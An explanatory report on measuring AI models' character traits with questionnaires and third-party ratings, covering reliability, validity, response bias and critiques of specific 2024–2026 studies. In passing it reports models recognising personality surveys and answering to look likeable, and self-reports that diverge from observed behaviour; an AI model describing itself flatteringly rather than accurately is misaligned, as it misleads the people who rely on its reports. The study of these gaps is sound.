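# Measuring stable character traits in AI models through questionnaires and third-party ratings

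## What a character profile of an AI model claims, and why one rater is not enough

A character profile of an AI model is a set of scores for traits such as honesty, caution or agreeableness. Researchers usually produce one by giving a personality questionnaire to a large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and averaging its answers. The methods come from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero et al., 2026) notes that these questionnaires are now used to characterise and compare models and to inform claims about AI governance, so it matters whether the scores describe how a model behaves or only how it fills in questionnaires.

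Suppose a researcher asks a model to rate the statements "I give honest answers" and "I am careful" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and it answers 5 to both. The researcher asks again in fresh conversations, with nothing carried over, and after thirty rounds every answer is still 5. Contreras (2026) used this procedure in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, giving 300 items to each model thirty times. The repeated 5s show only that the model answers these questions consistently and will very probably give the same answers again. The results would be the same if the model were honest and careful in its work, if training had given it a flattering stock description of itself, or if it agreed with nearly any statement. Contreras suspects the training, which may shape how models describe themselves without making their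 other behaviour match.

### Items, scales and raters

In this report, a character trait is a tendency to behave in a certain way across situations and over time. The term implies nothing about inner experience. Psychologists distinguish traits, such as shyness, from temporary states, such as nervousness before an exam. The most widely used set of human traits is the Big Five (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and many studies of LLMs have adopted it.

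A questionnaire consists of items, which are statements or questions answered on a rating scale, often from 1 to 5. For some items, called reverse-keyed items, agreement counts against the trait. On a neuroticism scale, "I worry a lot" is an ordinary item and "I keep my cool" is a reverse-keyed one. Before averaging, the researcher subtracts the reverse-keyed answer from 6, so a 5 becomes a 1. A model that answers 5 to both statements therefore gets a neuroticism score of 3, the middle of the scale, even though its answers contradict each other. The researcher can detect this response bias, a tendency to favour one end of the scale or one labelled option whatever the item says, only by looking at the separate answers.

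A self-report is a model's answers to questionnaire items about itself. A third-party rating is a judgement of the model's traits by another rater, such as a human who reads its conversations, an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's outputs against written criteria) or an observer agent (a language model that converses with the model under study and then rates it).

### Reliability and validity

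Reliability is how consistently a score repeats across runs, items or raters. A kitchen scale is reliable if the same bag of flour weighs 500 grams on Monday and on Tuesday. Validity is how well a score reflects the trait it is named after. If a teacher used a spelling test to find out which pupils write well, the marks might hardly change from week to week, but they would be a poor measure of writing because good spellers can write muddled essays.

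The thirty fives resemble the spelling marks. They repeat perfectly, and nobody has yet compared them with anything the model does. The worry is a practical one: Contreras's questionnaire passed the usual reliability checks, but the models' self-reports had an average correlation of only .09 with human ratings of their behaviour. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together; at 0 they are unrelated.)

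One way to test validity is to measure the same trait in different ways. Suppose each of twenty drivers gets a caution score from themselves, from a regular passenger and from a recorder in the car. If all three sets of scores rank the drivers in roughly the same order, they have convergent validity. But some passengers may give drivers they like high marks for both caution and courtesy, so that both scores measure liking instead. To rule this out, the researcher needs evidence of discriminant validity, which shows that measures of different traits are distinguishable from one another. The multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations among several traits each measured in several ways, tests for both kinds of validity at once.

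### Traits as patterns of behaviour

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a deliberately behaviourist definition of a trait, based on a model's inputs and outputs rather than its internal states. The researcher picks a distribution of inputs, such as a set of factual questions, and collects the model's responses. A measure then turns each batch of input-response pairs into a score, such as the percentage of questions the model answered truthfully. The trait is that score, and a character, or profile, is a list of such scores.

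Ward and colleagues add a condition of consistency so that a score reached by luck does not count. The smaller the mean squared deviation of a model's scores from a given value, the more consistently it exhibits the trait at that value. Suppose one model answers 80% of questions truthfully in every batch, while another alternates between 100% and 60%. Both average 80%, but the squared deviations from 80 average 0 for the steady model and 400 for the erratic one, so only the steady model has the trait "80% truthful" in any useful sense. In a demonstration, the researchers drew 100 yes-or-no questions about attitudes to LGBTQ people, collected answers from several OpenAI models, and repeated the sampling 100 times. GPT-4 expressed the least hostility and had the narrowest spread of scores, while GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were higher on both measures.

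The researchers also examined what happens within a conversation. A trait is stationary if the distribution of scores stays the same as the conversation goes on, and reflective if it comes to mirror earlier behaviour in the same conversation. To tell these apart, they filled the start of a conversation with ready-made answers and then scored the model's own next answers. GPT-4's harmfulness hardly depended on the planted answers, whereas that of an older model, davinci, followed them. GPT-4's truthfulness was less robust. After ten planted answers of low truthfulness, its average score stayed roughly the same but its scores varied more. Longer runs of false answers also lowered the average. These models are old now, but the result matters for any profile because one trait can stay steady in a model while another changes with the conversation.

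The definition does not assume that a model has beliefs, intentions or feelings behind its outputs, but it does assume that the chosen measure captures the behaviour its name suggests. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the results of their own multiple-choice tests may not carry over to other inputs. In the opening case, the thirty scores of five do show a consistent trait, but only on an input distribution that contains two questions about the model itself. Anyone who publishes a profile calling the model "careful" is making a claim about many other inputs.

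In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) list six features that psychologists require of a human trait: it is internal to the person, stable over time, consistent across situations, different from one person to the next, relevant to behaviour, and suitable as a summary of it. They conclude from a literature review that LLMs' answers to Big Five tests fully satisfy none of the six. A behaviourist can readily give up the requirement that a trait be internal, but a profile without stability, consistency and relevance to behaviour would be no use to anyone choosing or overseeing a model.

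### Why psychologists also ask other people

Self-report is by far the most common method in human personality research, though Paulhus and Vazire's *The Self-Report Method* traces criticism of it back to 1927. Its great advantage is that people know their own fears, hopes and memories in a way no observer can. W. W. Norton's *Personality Data* points out that some self-reports are even true by definition, because someone who feels high self-esteem has it. But people have trouble seeing their own behaviour from the outside, and they have a stake in how they are judged. Psychologists therefore also ask informants, such as friends, relatives or colleagues, to rate the person. Informants see the behaviour but must guess at the thoughts behind it, and they make mistakes of their own, often out of affection.

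In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl compared people's ratings of themselves, and ratings by people close to them, with how they behaved in daily life. For four days, participants wore a sound recorder that switched on at intervals. Vazire reports in *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (National Humanities Center, 2010) that the two kinds of rating were about equally accurate overall, but about different things. Participants were better at judging how much they argued, while people close to them were better at judging how regularly the participants went to class.

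In the same essay, Vazire describes a laboratory study in which whether people or their friends gave more accurate ratings depended on the trait. To measure anxiety, for instance, she had participants give a speech to a stern experimenter about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, and coders later counted their nervous movements on video. Self-ratings were more accurate than friends' ratings for anxiety and self-esteem, less accurate for intelligence and creativity, and no different for talkativeness and assertiveness.

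The friends did better because they put people in the right order, even though they tended to rate the participants more favorably than the participants rated themselves. Suppose three people deserve a 2, a 3 and a 4 for creativity, and their friends give them 4, 4.5 and 5. Every rating is too high, but the ranking is correct. Vazire writes for the Association for Psychological Science that self-ratings on such traits were "all over the place", with some people too generous to themselves and others too harsh. Correlations between raters reflect ranking, not level, so a measure can do well on them even if its ratings are too high for everyone.

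*An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) pooled the research on ratings by others in three meta-analyses and called the method "dramatically underutilized". *Beyond Self-Reports* (Huang and Hadfi, 2025) summarizes this work as showing that other people's ratings often predict academic and job performance better than self-ratings do, and that several raters predict better than one. The gain from adding raters depends on their making different errors. If a person's self-rating agrees with the rating of a stranger who has no reason to flatter them, the agreement is hard to explain except by the trait. Agreement between two friends who have heard the same gossip is weaker evidence, and so might be agreement between two language models trained on much the same data.

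People's ratings of themselves should agree most with others' ratings of them on traits that are easy to see and carry little praise or blame. The psychologist David Funder proposed that a judge gets a trait right only when relevant behaviour is available and the judge notices it and interprets it correctly. These conditions are easier to meet for talkativeness than for private worry. In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Vazire (2010) predicted that people judge themselves more accurately than others do on traits that are hard to observe, such as neuroticism, but less accurately on traits that are highly desirable or undesirable.

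This is a problem for profiles of AI models, because buyers and regulators want to know about honesty and caution, which people see as virtues. Honesty is also hard to see, because a rater has to know whether an answer was true and sometimes whether the model had the means to know better. The length of an answer is easy to see and morally neutral, but few buyers or regulators would want a profile for that. Contreras found the human pattern only in part. Wordiness was the one trait on which self-report and human ratings showed some convergence. They did not converge on caution, which human raters judged most reliably.

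### What changes when the subject is a model

A person who answers the same item thirty times remembers the previous answers and may repeat them to be consistent. A model in a fresh conversation has no such memory, but its repeated answers can seem falsely reliable for a different reason. An LLM generates text by drawing each next word, or part of a word, from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are. If the researcher always takes the most probable word instead, the text is in principle the same every time, and thirty identical answers are no more informative than one. If the words are sampled, repetition mostly reveals the shape of the distribution. For the seven models in Contreras's study whose probabilities were available, the average over thirty runs matched the score computed directly from those probabilities almost exactly (r =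 .999). Thirty runs therefore give a precise measurement for one occasion, but stability over time needs separate evidence, and the few studies that Zierahn and colleagues found on it disagree.

Studies of AI models also have few subjects. A psychologist can recruit a thousand people, but only a few dozen suitably distinct models may be available, and many of those belong to the same family. Contreras collected 258,097 responses, but they came from 25 models, including several sizes of the same family from each of four developers. Questions about how traits vary between models depend on model-level scores, one per model for each trait, so the sample size is 25. With a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about .40 to be significant at the conventional 5% level.

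### Default character and prompted persona

The largest difference is that a few lines of text can give a model another character. A system prompt, the instructions that a developer or operator places before the conversation, may tell the model to be a timid librarian or a boastful pirate. Models also have a default character, the helpful Assistant. They learn it in post-training, the stage of training after a model has learned to predict text.

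Questionnaires are a poor measure of prompted personality. Huang and Hadfi gave 100 agents built on GPT-4o a personality by prompt, with a set strength for each of the Big Five, and then had them fill in a 50-item questionnaire. The self-reports correlated between .93 and .97 with the strengths in the prompts. Human raters who read the agents' dialogues disagreed with the self-reports on some traits, and their openness ratings correlated slightly negatively with them (−.25). The human sample was small, but Huang and Hadfi argue persuasively that the agents' answers largely repeated their instructions. A score obtained this way is evidence about a persona and how well the model follows a prompt, and it should be reported separately from a score for the default character. The distinction also weakens part of the case in *LLMs Aren't Human*, which counts the many studies in which models adopt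 a prescribed personality as evidence against consistency, because a model that can adopt a persona may still have a consistent default character.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from editor to oracle, and recorded the models' internal activations, the numbers that the network computes as it writes. The roles differed mainly along a dimension from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as consultants and reviewers. The default Assistant lay almost at the professional end, though it differed between models. Gemma's default resembled traits such as calm and methodical, while Llama's resembled patient and diplomatic.

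The models stayed near their default Assistant character during coding and other bounded tasks, but reliably moved away from it when users made emotional disclosures or asked them to reflect on their own workings. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only loosely tethers a model to that character. They studied models of 27 to 70 billion parameters, and larger commercial systems may drift less. Still, an observer agent that questions a model at length about its own nature could shift the character it is meant to rate. A single questionnaire item in a fresh conversation is much less likely to do so.

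## Choosing the traits and putting the questions to the model

Most researchers choose which traits to measure by borrowing a questionnaire written for people, usually one for the Big Five. Two other human inventories look more useful to a buyer who cares about honesty or caution. HEXACO measures six traits: emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness and honesty-humility, which is its main addition to the Big Five. The VIA Classification of Strengths and Virtues lists 24 "character strengths", including honesty, prudence, fairness and kindness. Instead of borrowing a questionnaire, researchers can write new items about what AI models do.

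### How far character and personality overlap in people

Psychologists derived the Big Five and HEXACO statistically, from the way words and questionnaire answers about people cluster together. The VIA list came out of a three-year literature review, with advice from experts. The VIA is meant to measure character and the other two personality, but the scales may overlap, so a model may not have a separate profile of each. In *Are Measures of Character and Personality Distinct?*, McGrath, Hall-Simmonds and Goldberg (2017) tested how far the scales overlap in two samples of people, about 600 homeowners in Oregon and 498 online workers.

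McGrath and colleagues compared the VIA strengths with facets, the narrow scales that make up each broad trait. To decide how high a correlation must be before two scales count as the same, they looked at pairs of scales from different inventories that were meant to measure the same facet. These pairs correlated .68 on average, while different facets of one broad trait correlated .31. The researchers therefore took a correlation of .60 or more as a sign that two scales were redundant, and one below .50 as a sign that they measured related but distinct traits.

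Measurement error lowers every observed correlation, so they also estimated what each would be if both scales were perfectly reliable, dividing it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Among the online workers, VIA honesty correlated .56 with HEXACO diligence. The reliabilities were .81 and .86, so the corrected correlation is .56 / √(.81 × .86) = .67, below the .80 they required to call two scales redundant.

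By these standards, 8 of the 24 strengths were largely redundant with a single HEXACO facet, including kindness, prudence and perseverance. Only one, appreciation of beauty, was largely redundant with a Big Five facet. HEXACO is therefore the better personality inventory for covering moral character, at least in people.

Honesty was not among the eight. Its closest HEXACO facet was fairness in the Oregon sample and diligence in the other. Both inventories have a fairness scale, but the HEXACO one is mostly about not cheating, and it was not the best predictor of the VIA one. If two developers publish "honesty" or "fairness" scores from different inventories, the scores may describe different things, and a reader has to check the items to find out.

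All ten items in each scale of the standard VIA questionnaire are positively worded. This is a serious problem for testing models, because a model that agreed with everything would score high on all 24 strengths. For the inventory used in Oregon, researchers rewrote three or four items per scale so that agreeing with them lowered the score for that strength.

### Do Big Five items apply to a model?

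In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn and colleagues tested Big Five inventories on LLMs in three stages. They began with content validity, which is how relevant a questionnaire's items are to the trait in the group answering them. An item about parties may be a good indicator of extraversion among students but irrelevant for a text generator. None of the five inventories they assessed had sufficient content validity in its original human wording, but items adapted for LLMs could reach it.

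They then gave the best inventory to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. If all the scores together had a standard deviation of one point on a five-point scale, the models' averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.17 points, which leaves very little basis for ranking them.

The last stage tested whether the answers fell into the same five groups as people's answers do, and they did not. Four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of .92 or higher, so a model's score on any of the four practically determined its scores on the others. In people, by McGrath and colleagues' figures, even facets of the same broad trait correlate only .39 after correction for error. Zierahn and colleagues also compared base models, which have not gone through post-training, with their instruction-tuned versions, and the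 results suggested that the training moves scores towards socially desirable traits.

They conclude that Big Five scores do not measure in LLMs what they measure in people, and that using them to compare or govern models is misleading. The 3% on its own could come from a good questionnaire, because developers may train their models towards much the same helpful manner, which would put the models' true scores close together. But similar training does not explain why four traits merged, and either way a buyer could not use such scores to choose between models. The result for the adapted items is a warning to anyone writing new ones that items can make sense for a model and still fail to separate the traits they were written for.

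*The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) reports a smaller experiment that supports the same conclusion. Researchers gave conversational agents a short Big Five questionnaire. Seven items belonged to no factor, and when the researchers forced the analysis to produce five factors, the first mixed items from four traits. The sample was small and the questionnaire has only two items per facet, so this is weak evidence by itself.

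Several research groups have written instruments specifically for LLMs. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) names the Machine Personality Inventory and TRAIT as two of the most representative. The shorter version of the Machine Personality Inventory has 120 items, and TRAIT has 8,000 situational judgement tests, which describe a scene and ask what the respondent would do. Both still measure traits taken from human psychology, namely the Big Five and, in TRAIT, also narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Contreras instead built a questionnaire from the behaviour of models.

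### Can a score describe behaviour without implying a person?

*LLMs Aren't Human*, a conceptual critique, explains why a human list of traits may not fit a language model. Zierahn and colleagues point out that psychologists arrived at the Big Five by summarising the words people use to describe one another, so there is no reason to expect the same five dimensions to summarise a language model. They give "I am the life of the party" and "I leave my belongings around" as examples of questionnaire items that do not apply to models, and they cite several studies in which models often refused to answer. They would rather researchers study how a model's style of response affects people's work with it than ask whether it is "agreeable". They also suggest stable characteristics that models might have of their own, such as how strictly a model follows instructions.

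The best reply is that a score can describe behaviour without implying that there is a person behind it. A mechanic may call an engine temperamental, and the word is useful if it predicts how often the engine stalls. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) take this position in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*. They look for response patterns that a model reproduces and that distinguish it from other models, but decline to infer human-like traits from these patterns. Zierahn and colleagues partly accept this reply, allowing that personality tests may provide a standardised vocabulary for how models interact with people.

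The reply answers the objection about treating software as a person, but the empirical problem remains. "Agreeable" is useful shorthand only if models that score high on it behave differently from models that score low.

Shao and colleagues' nine models differed on 19 of 20 dimensions. A classifier given one run of answers, including which items a model had left unanswered, identified the right model about 84% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. These results are compatible with the finding that models account for only 3% of the variance, because a classifier can succeed if each model repeats a few peculiar answers from run to run, whether or not those answers reflect a trait. Some of the largest differences were also on dominance and anti-egalitarianism, which lie outside the Big Five.

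### Writing items for a model

Each questionnaire item for a model should describe something that another rater could observe. A rater with a transcript can check "I point out errors in my earlier answers", but nobody can check "I feel anxious about mistakes". Human raters and LLM judges can then rate the model on the same item, reworded in the third person. Items should not presuppose that the model has a body, possessions, a childhood or friends.

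Each questionnaire item should also specify a situation. A person can respond to "I usually double-check my work" by thinking back over the past month, but a model in a fresh conversation has no record of its other conversations. Specifying a situation does not supply that record, but it makes clear what the model is predicting about itself.

The table shows how two human items might change under these rules. Each new item has a partner with the opposite wording.

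| Human item | Version for a model | Partner with opposite wording |
|---|---|---|
| I leave my belongings around. | When I finish a coding task, I leave temporary files in the project. | When I finish a coding task, I delete the temporary files I created. |
| I worry about things. | When a user asks a routine question, I add warnings about unlikely problems. | When a user asks a routine question, I answer without warnings about unlikely problems. |

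"I leave my belongings around" is a reverse-keyed item for conscientiousness. A model has no belongings, but a coding agent creates files, and other people have to deal with any it leaves behind. The new item is about files left behind at the end of a coding task, so raters know where to look. It keeps the original scoring direction and the idea of leaving things for others to deal with. Researchers should use it only for models that can create files.

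"I worry about things" needs a larger change because it describes a feeling. The new version replaces the feeling with text that a reader can find and count. The words "routine" and "unlikely" exclude sensible warnings, such as one about mixing two drugs. But a model may add needless warnings because its developer trained it to, without anything resembling worry. The new item therefore no longer measures neuroticism, and the scale should have a plainer name, such as "unnecessary warnings". Some items are not worth adapting. For example, a version of "I am the life of the party" about jokes in a chat would measure joking, which is only a small part of extraversion.

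A scale needs equal numbers of forward and reverse-keyed items so that a tendency to agree cancels out. If a model's true position on a trait is 3, the middle of the 1-to-5 answer range, but its answers are all one point too far towards "agree", it answers 4 to every item. A forward item then counts as 4 and a reverse-keyed item as 6 − 4 = 2. With eight forward and two reverse-keyed items, the model's score is (8 × 4 + 2 × 2) / 10 = 3.6. With five of each, it is 3, the true value.

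Real models can be much more one-sided. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models, and five of them returned the same number for every item. Meyer and colleagues note that many widely used instruments have few or no reverse-keyed items. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* also reports that models tend to agree with items on a well-known 50-item Big Five questionnaire, in patterns highly unusual for humans. Balanced wording corrects only for a preference for one end of the scale. Correcting for a model's general tendency to describe itself as good requires other methods, such as matching items for desirability.

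Another reason to use new wording is that a model may already have learned the usual answers to existing questions. *FATE-5* (2026), a paper on controlling Big Five traits in LLMs, points out that widely available questionnaire items may appear in a model's training data. The paper also used one set of inventories to train its models and another to evaluate them, a sensible precaution for any developer that trains a model's character and then wants to measure it.

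### The "not applicable" option and what it costs

If a questionnaire has no "not applicable" (N/A) option, a model must either refuse an item that doesn't apply to it or pick a meaningless number, which then counts toward the average. An N/A option prevents this, but it leaves more gaps for some models and traits than for others. In Shao and colleagues' study, 13.32% of items had no valid answer. The share was 37.81% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.94% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. By trait, it was 27.44% for emotional stability and less than 3.4% each for dominance and sadistic impulse.

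Shao and colleagues averaged whatever items were left on a scale, even if only one remained, so two models' scores on the same scale can come from different items. Missing answers can also undo the balance between forward and reverse-keyed items. If the model that answers 4 to everything marks three of its five reverse-keyed items N/A, the remaining seven average (5 × 4 + 2 × 2) / 7 = 3.43, and the bias affects the score again.

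McGrath and colleagues were stricter with people in Oregon, dropping a scale score unless the person had completed at least 75% of the scale's items. For a model, it would be better to set separate minimums for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, and to publish the N/A rate beside each score. The rate is itself informative, since Shao and colleagues' classifiers identified the right model in roughly 67% to 78% of cases from the pattern of unanswered items alone.

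### Putting the items to the model

A researcher can put each item in a fresh conversation or present the whole form at once. The whole form is cheaper to run and closer to the way people take a test. But the model generates each answer from text that includes its previous answers, so early answers can influence later ones. A run of items also makes the form's purpose obvious. Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want to Be Liked* describes a study in which models identified Big Five surveys as surveys of psychological traits after a handful of questions. Like people, they tended to answer in ways that made them look likeable. Meyer and colleagues used one item per conversation, as did Shao and colleagues, and this is the better default. Anyone who has to use the whole form should shuffle the items between runs.

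The number of runs needed depends on the temperature. Suppose a model gives the answer 4 a probability of 55% and the answer 3 a probability of 45%. At temperature 0, it answers 4 every time, which hides how close the two probabilities are. If the researcher samples from these probabilities instead, the long-run average is 3.55. The standard error of the estimate is about 0.22 with five runs and about 0.09 with thirty. Averaging over many items reduces the error further, so five runs may be enough for a long scale. Once the error is small, varying the wording of the instructions is more useful than adding runs.

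Temperature can also change the scores themselves. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, gave a Big Five inventory to six models at different temperatures and found that neuroticism and extraversion were sensitive to temperature. A published profile should therefore state the temperature used. Testing at each provider's default measures the model as most developers will use it, but the defaults may differ, in which case a difference between two models' scores may be partly due to temperature.

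The system prompt needs the same care. A provider's chat product usually adds its own instructions before the conversation, but the model usually runs without them when a researcher uses it through the provider's programming interface (API). A profile measured without those instructions may not hold for the chat product.

Some models favour a particular label or position among the options. To detect this, the researcher can reverse the scale in half of the runs, so that 1 means "strongly agree" and 5 means "strongly disagree". A model that favours high numbers will keep giving them after the reversal instead of changing its number to match the words. The format matters too. *FATE-5* cites work in which rating scales gave substantially different estimates of a model's personality from forced choices, where the model has to pick one of several statements.

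Researchers then have to turn the output into a score. One method, constrained generation, lets the model produce only valid options. It always yields a number, but it hides every refusal. The other method searches the model's free text for an answer, and a careless search will extract a 5 from "3 out of 5". Meyer and colleagues used constrained generation for open-source models and text search for proprietary ones, so some of the difference they found between the two groups could come from the difference in method. With either method, researchers should keep the raw output and count N/A answers, refusals, empty replies and unreadable ones separately.

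Researchers should also record the exact model identifier, the test dates, the language and whether any reasoning mode was on. Providers update models often, and a profile labeled only with a product line may describe a version no longer available.

### A protocol from 2026 and what its instructions may cause

Shao and colleagues document their procedure unusually well. They gave nine models seven questionnaires with 157 items in total, in English and Chinese, five times each, for 14,130 planned requests. Each request was an independent conversation with a single item, so the fixed order of the items matters little. The researchers limited replies to 32 tokens (words or parts of words), turned reasoning modes off, and left temperature at each provider's default. They recorded exact model identifiers and published the full text of their prompts, so readers can examine how the prompts might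 have affected the scores.

Every request began by naming the questionnaire. A name like "Short Sadistic Impulse Scale" reveals what is being measured, which putting each item in a separate conversation is supposed to prevent. The prompt continued, "Answer as the current AI model from your usual stable tendencies." This instruction may make the model more likely to give a standard self-description, and so make the five runs more alike.

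For fictional or policy-sensitive items, the prompt told the models to answer "under normal safety constraints". Most models then scored low on sadistic impulse, dominance and moral disengagement, and rarely left those items unanswered. Shao and colleagues attribute the low scores to the models' training and deployment, and suggest that models more readily answer items that have a clear moral norm. Both explanations are plausible, but the safety instruction could have produced the same results.

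The prompt included two instructions to answer N/A if an item had no stable counterpart in an AI. But when a model did so, the researchers sent the request again, up to five attempts in all, and kept the first valid number. Suppose a model replies N/A to an item 80% of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance of five N/A replies in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the item would still receive a numeric score in about two runs out of three. The published N/A rates are therefore lower than the rate at which the models gave that reply, and some scores come from answers that a model gave only after several N/A replies. It would be better to repeat a request only after a technical failure and to accept N/A the first time.

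Shao and colleagues tested a second, slightly reworded prompt, and scores changed noticeably for some models, most of all on a questionnaire about moral values. They ran the first prompt in April 2026 and the second in June, and they acknowledge that changes to the models in between may account for part of the difference. The second prompt also kept the lines about stable tendencies and safety constraints. To find out what those lines do, a researcher would have to run the same items in the same week with and without them, and with the name of the questionnaire removed.

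## Checking whether the answers are reliable or merely one-sided

Researchers check reliability by repeating a measurement, varying one thing, and seeing how much the scores change. Each check detects only the errors that come from the thing varied, so a questionnaire can pass one check and fail another.

| What the researcher changes | Error the check detects |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same items again) | Random variation in sampled text and, after a longer gap, updates by the provider |
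| Order of the answer options | A preference for a number, letter or position |
| Wording of the items, with the same meaning | Dependence on particular words |
| What comes before each item in the conversation | Influence of earlier answers on later ones |
| Language | Dependence on the language or on the translation |
| The item itself, within one scale | Items that do not belong together |

### Repeat runs

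More variation in a profile is acceptable when the models differ more from each other. Psychometricians therefore express reliability as the variance between respondents' true scores divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance.

In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, researchers gave three OpenAI models the Big Five Inventory (BFI), a 44-item questionnaire, twenty times each. The table shows their average scores on two traits, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

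| | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 (0.12) | 4.12 (0.32) | 4.69 (0.16) |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 (0.13) | 4.27 (0.32) | 4.27 (0.18) |

Scores vary about equally between runs on both traits, with an error variance of about 0.05. For conscientiousness, the variance between models is about 0.12 after allowing for error, so the reliability of a single run is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.05) = .71. For agreeableness, the models' averages differ by no more than chance could produce, so the reliability is about zero. Averaging twenty runs would raise the reliability for conscientiousness to about .98 but leave it at zero for agreeableness, because extra runs help only if the models differ. Three models are far too few to estimate either reliability well, but a small standard deviation across runs does not by itself make a score useful for comparing models.

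Few researchers have repeated a questionnaire after a longer gap. Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026) describes a University of Mainz study in which one chatbot gave very consistent answers to the same questions a day later. According to Scimex's *Do chatbots have distinct, reliable personalities?*, researchers at the University of Novi Sad found that Llama 3 and GPT-4o were more consistent, while GPT-4 and Gemini varied in their reliability over time. To claim stability over months, a developer has to repeat the test over that period with the same model identifier.

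### Options, wording and conversation history

Repeating a question unchanged cannot reveal a bias toward an option's label or position, so the researcher also has to vary the labels and order. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, cite work in which accuracy differed by up to 76 points between prompts with the same meaning, after changes as trivial as extra spaces or reordered options.

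The PERSIST study tested how the order and wording of the questions affected the answers. The researchers gave 25 open-source models the BFI and the Short Dark Triad, which has 27 items on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They put the questions in 250 random orders and had a language model write 100 rewordings of each question, which two of the researchers checked and improved. In most of the experiments the temperature was 0, so the differences came almost entirely from the changed text rather than from sampling. They then calculated the standard deviation of the answers to each question.

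Larger models answered more consistently, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. A model that answers 4 in nine orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. A BFI trait has about nine items, so the trait score has a standard deviation of only about 0.1 if the answers shift independently, and 0.3 if they all shift together. Both figures are small compared with the differences between people, whose BFI scores have standard deviations of 0.66 to 0.90, but large compared with the 0.03 that separated the three OpenAI models on agreeableness.

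The larger models' answers may also be more consistent partly because they are closer to the ends of the scale. Their average scores were more extreme than those of smaller models and often outside the usual human range. Tosato and colleagues point out that this may reduce variability without making the behaviour more stable, since an answer of 5, the top of the scale, cannot go higher.

PERSIST found that reordering the questions can by itself shift a model's scores considerably. The researchers asked the questions one at a time but normally kept the earlier questions and answers in the conversation. They note that reordering has no effect without that history, so a researcher can avoid the problem by asking each question in a fresh conversation.

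One test of the effect of conversation history compared answers to reworded questions with and without it. When the history was included, answers varied more for the 19 models below 50 billion parameters and less for the four larger ones. The larger models may have been sticking to their earlier answers. If so, their greater consistency within one conversation is not evidence that they would answer the same way in the next.

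For the four large models, rewording the questions changed the answers more than reordering them did. For the smaller ones, there was no significant difference. Rewording is therefore the more demanding check for the kind of model most people use, but it is also easier to get wrong because it can change what a question means. If "I often check my sources" becomes "I always check my sources", a model may give a different answer because the meaning has changed, not because its answers are unreliable.

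Tosato and colleagues adapted questionnaire items for LLMs, for example by changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". The adapted items were no steadier than the originals, so human wording is not the main cause of the variation. When models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their answers generally varied more from run to run, although most of the models that the researchers could check gave a higher probability to each answer they chose. The researchers suggest that a model writes a different justification each time, which leads to a different answer. Contreras could calculate scores directly from a model's probabilities without repeating the questionnaire, but this may not work for a model that reasons first, because its final probabilities depend on the reasoning it wrote in that run.

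Tosato and colleagues conclude that current LLMs may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour. This goes well beyond their evidence, which consists of questionnaire answers. They acknowledge that self-reports may not show how instability appears in models' behaviour.

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023), another group had already reached the opposite conclusion. They varied the language and other features of the BFI and found GPT-3.5-Turbo consistent. They compared the variance of the model's scores with the variance between people, which was 2.7 to 5.4 times as large, depending on the trait. In standard deviations, the model's scores under different conditions were spread 43% to 61% as widely as the scores of different people. If one person's extraversion score moved that much whenever someone rephrased the form, nobody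 would call the form reliable. The two groups disagree mainly about what to compare the model's variation with.

### Other languages

In a study published in *Royal Society Open Science* in 2026, researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China gave five chatbots the BFI-2, a newer, 60-item version of the Big Five Inventory. According to Digital Trends, ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat answered in English and Mandarin, and Le Chat also in French, with 30 runs per language. The chatbots' self-descriptions were favourable and quite stable. Their scores shifted with the language, but in no common direction. ChatGPT-4o's score for open-mindedness rose from 4.74 in English to 4.81 in Mandarin, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 4.83 to 4.81. Gemini scored higher on conscientiousness and lower on negative emotionality in Mandarin.

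The BFI-2 has twelve items per trait, so ChatGPT-4o's shift of 0.07 amounts to less than one answer moving by one step. Shifts of this size are still large compared with the differences between models. In English, DeepSeek-V3 scores 0.09 higher than ChatGPT-4o on open-mindedness, but in Mandarin the two score the same, so their ranking depends on which version is used.

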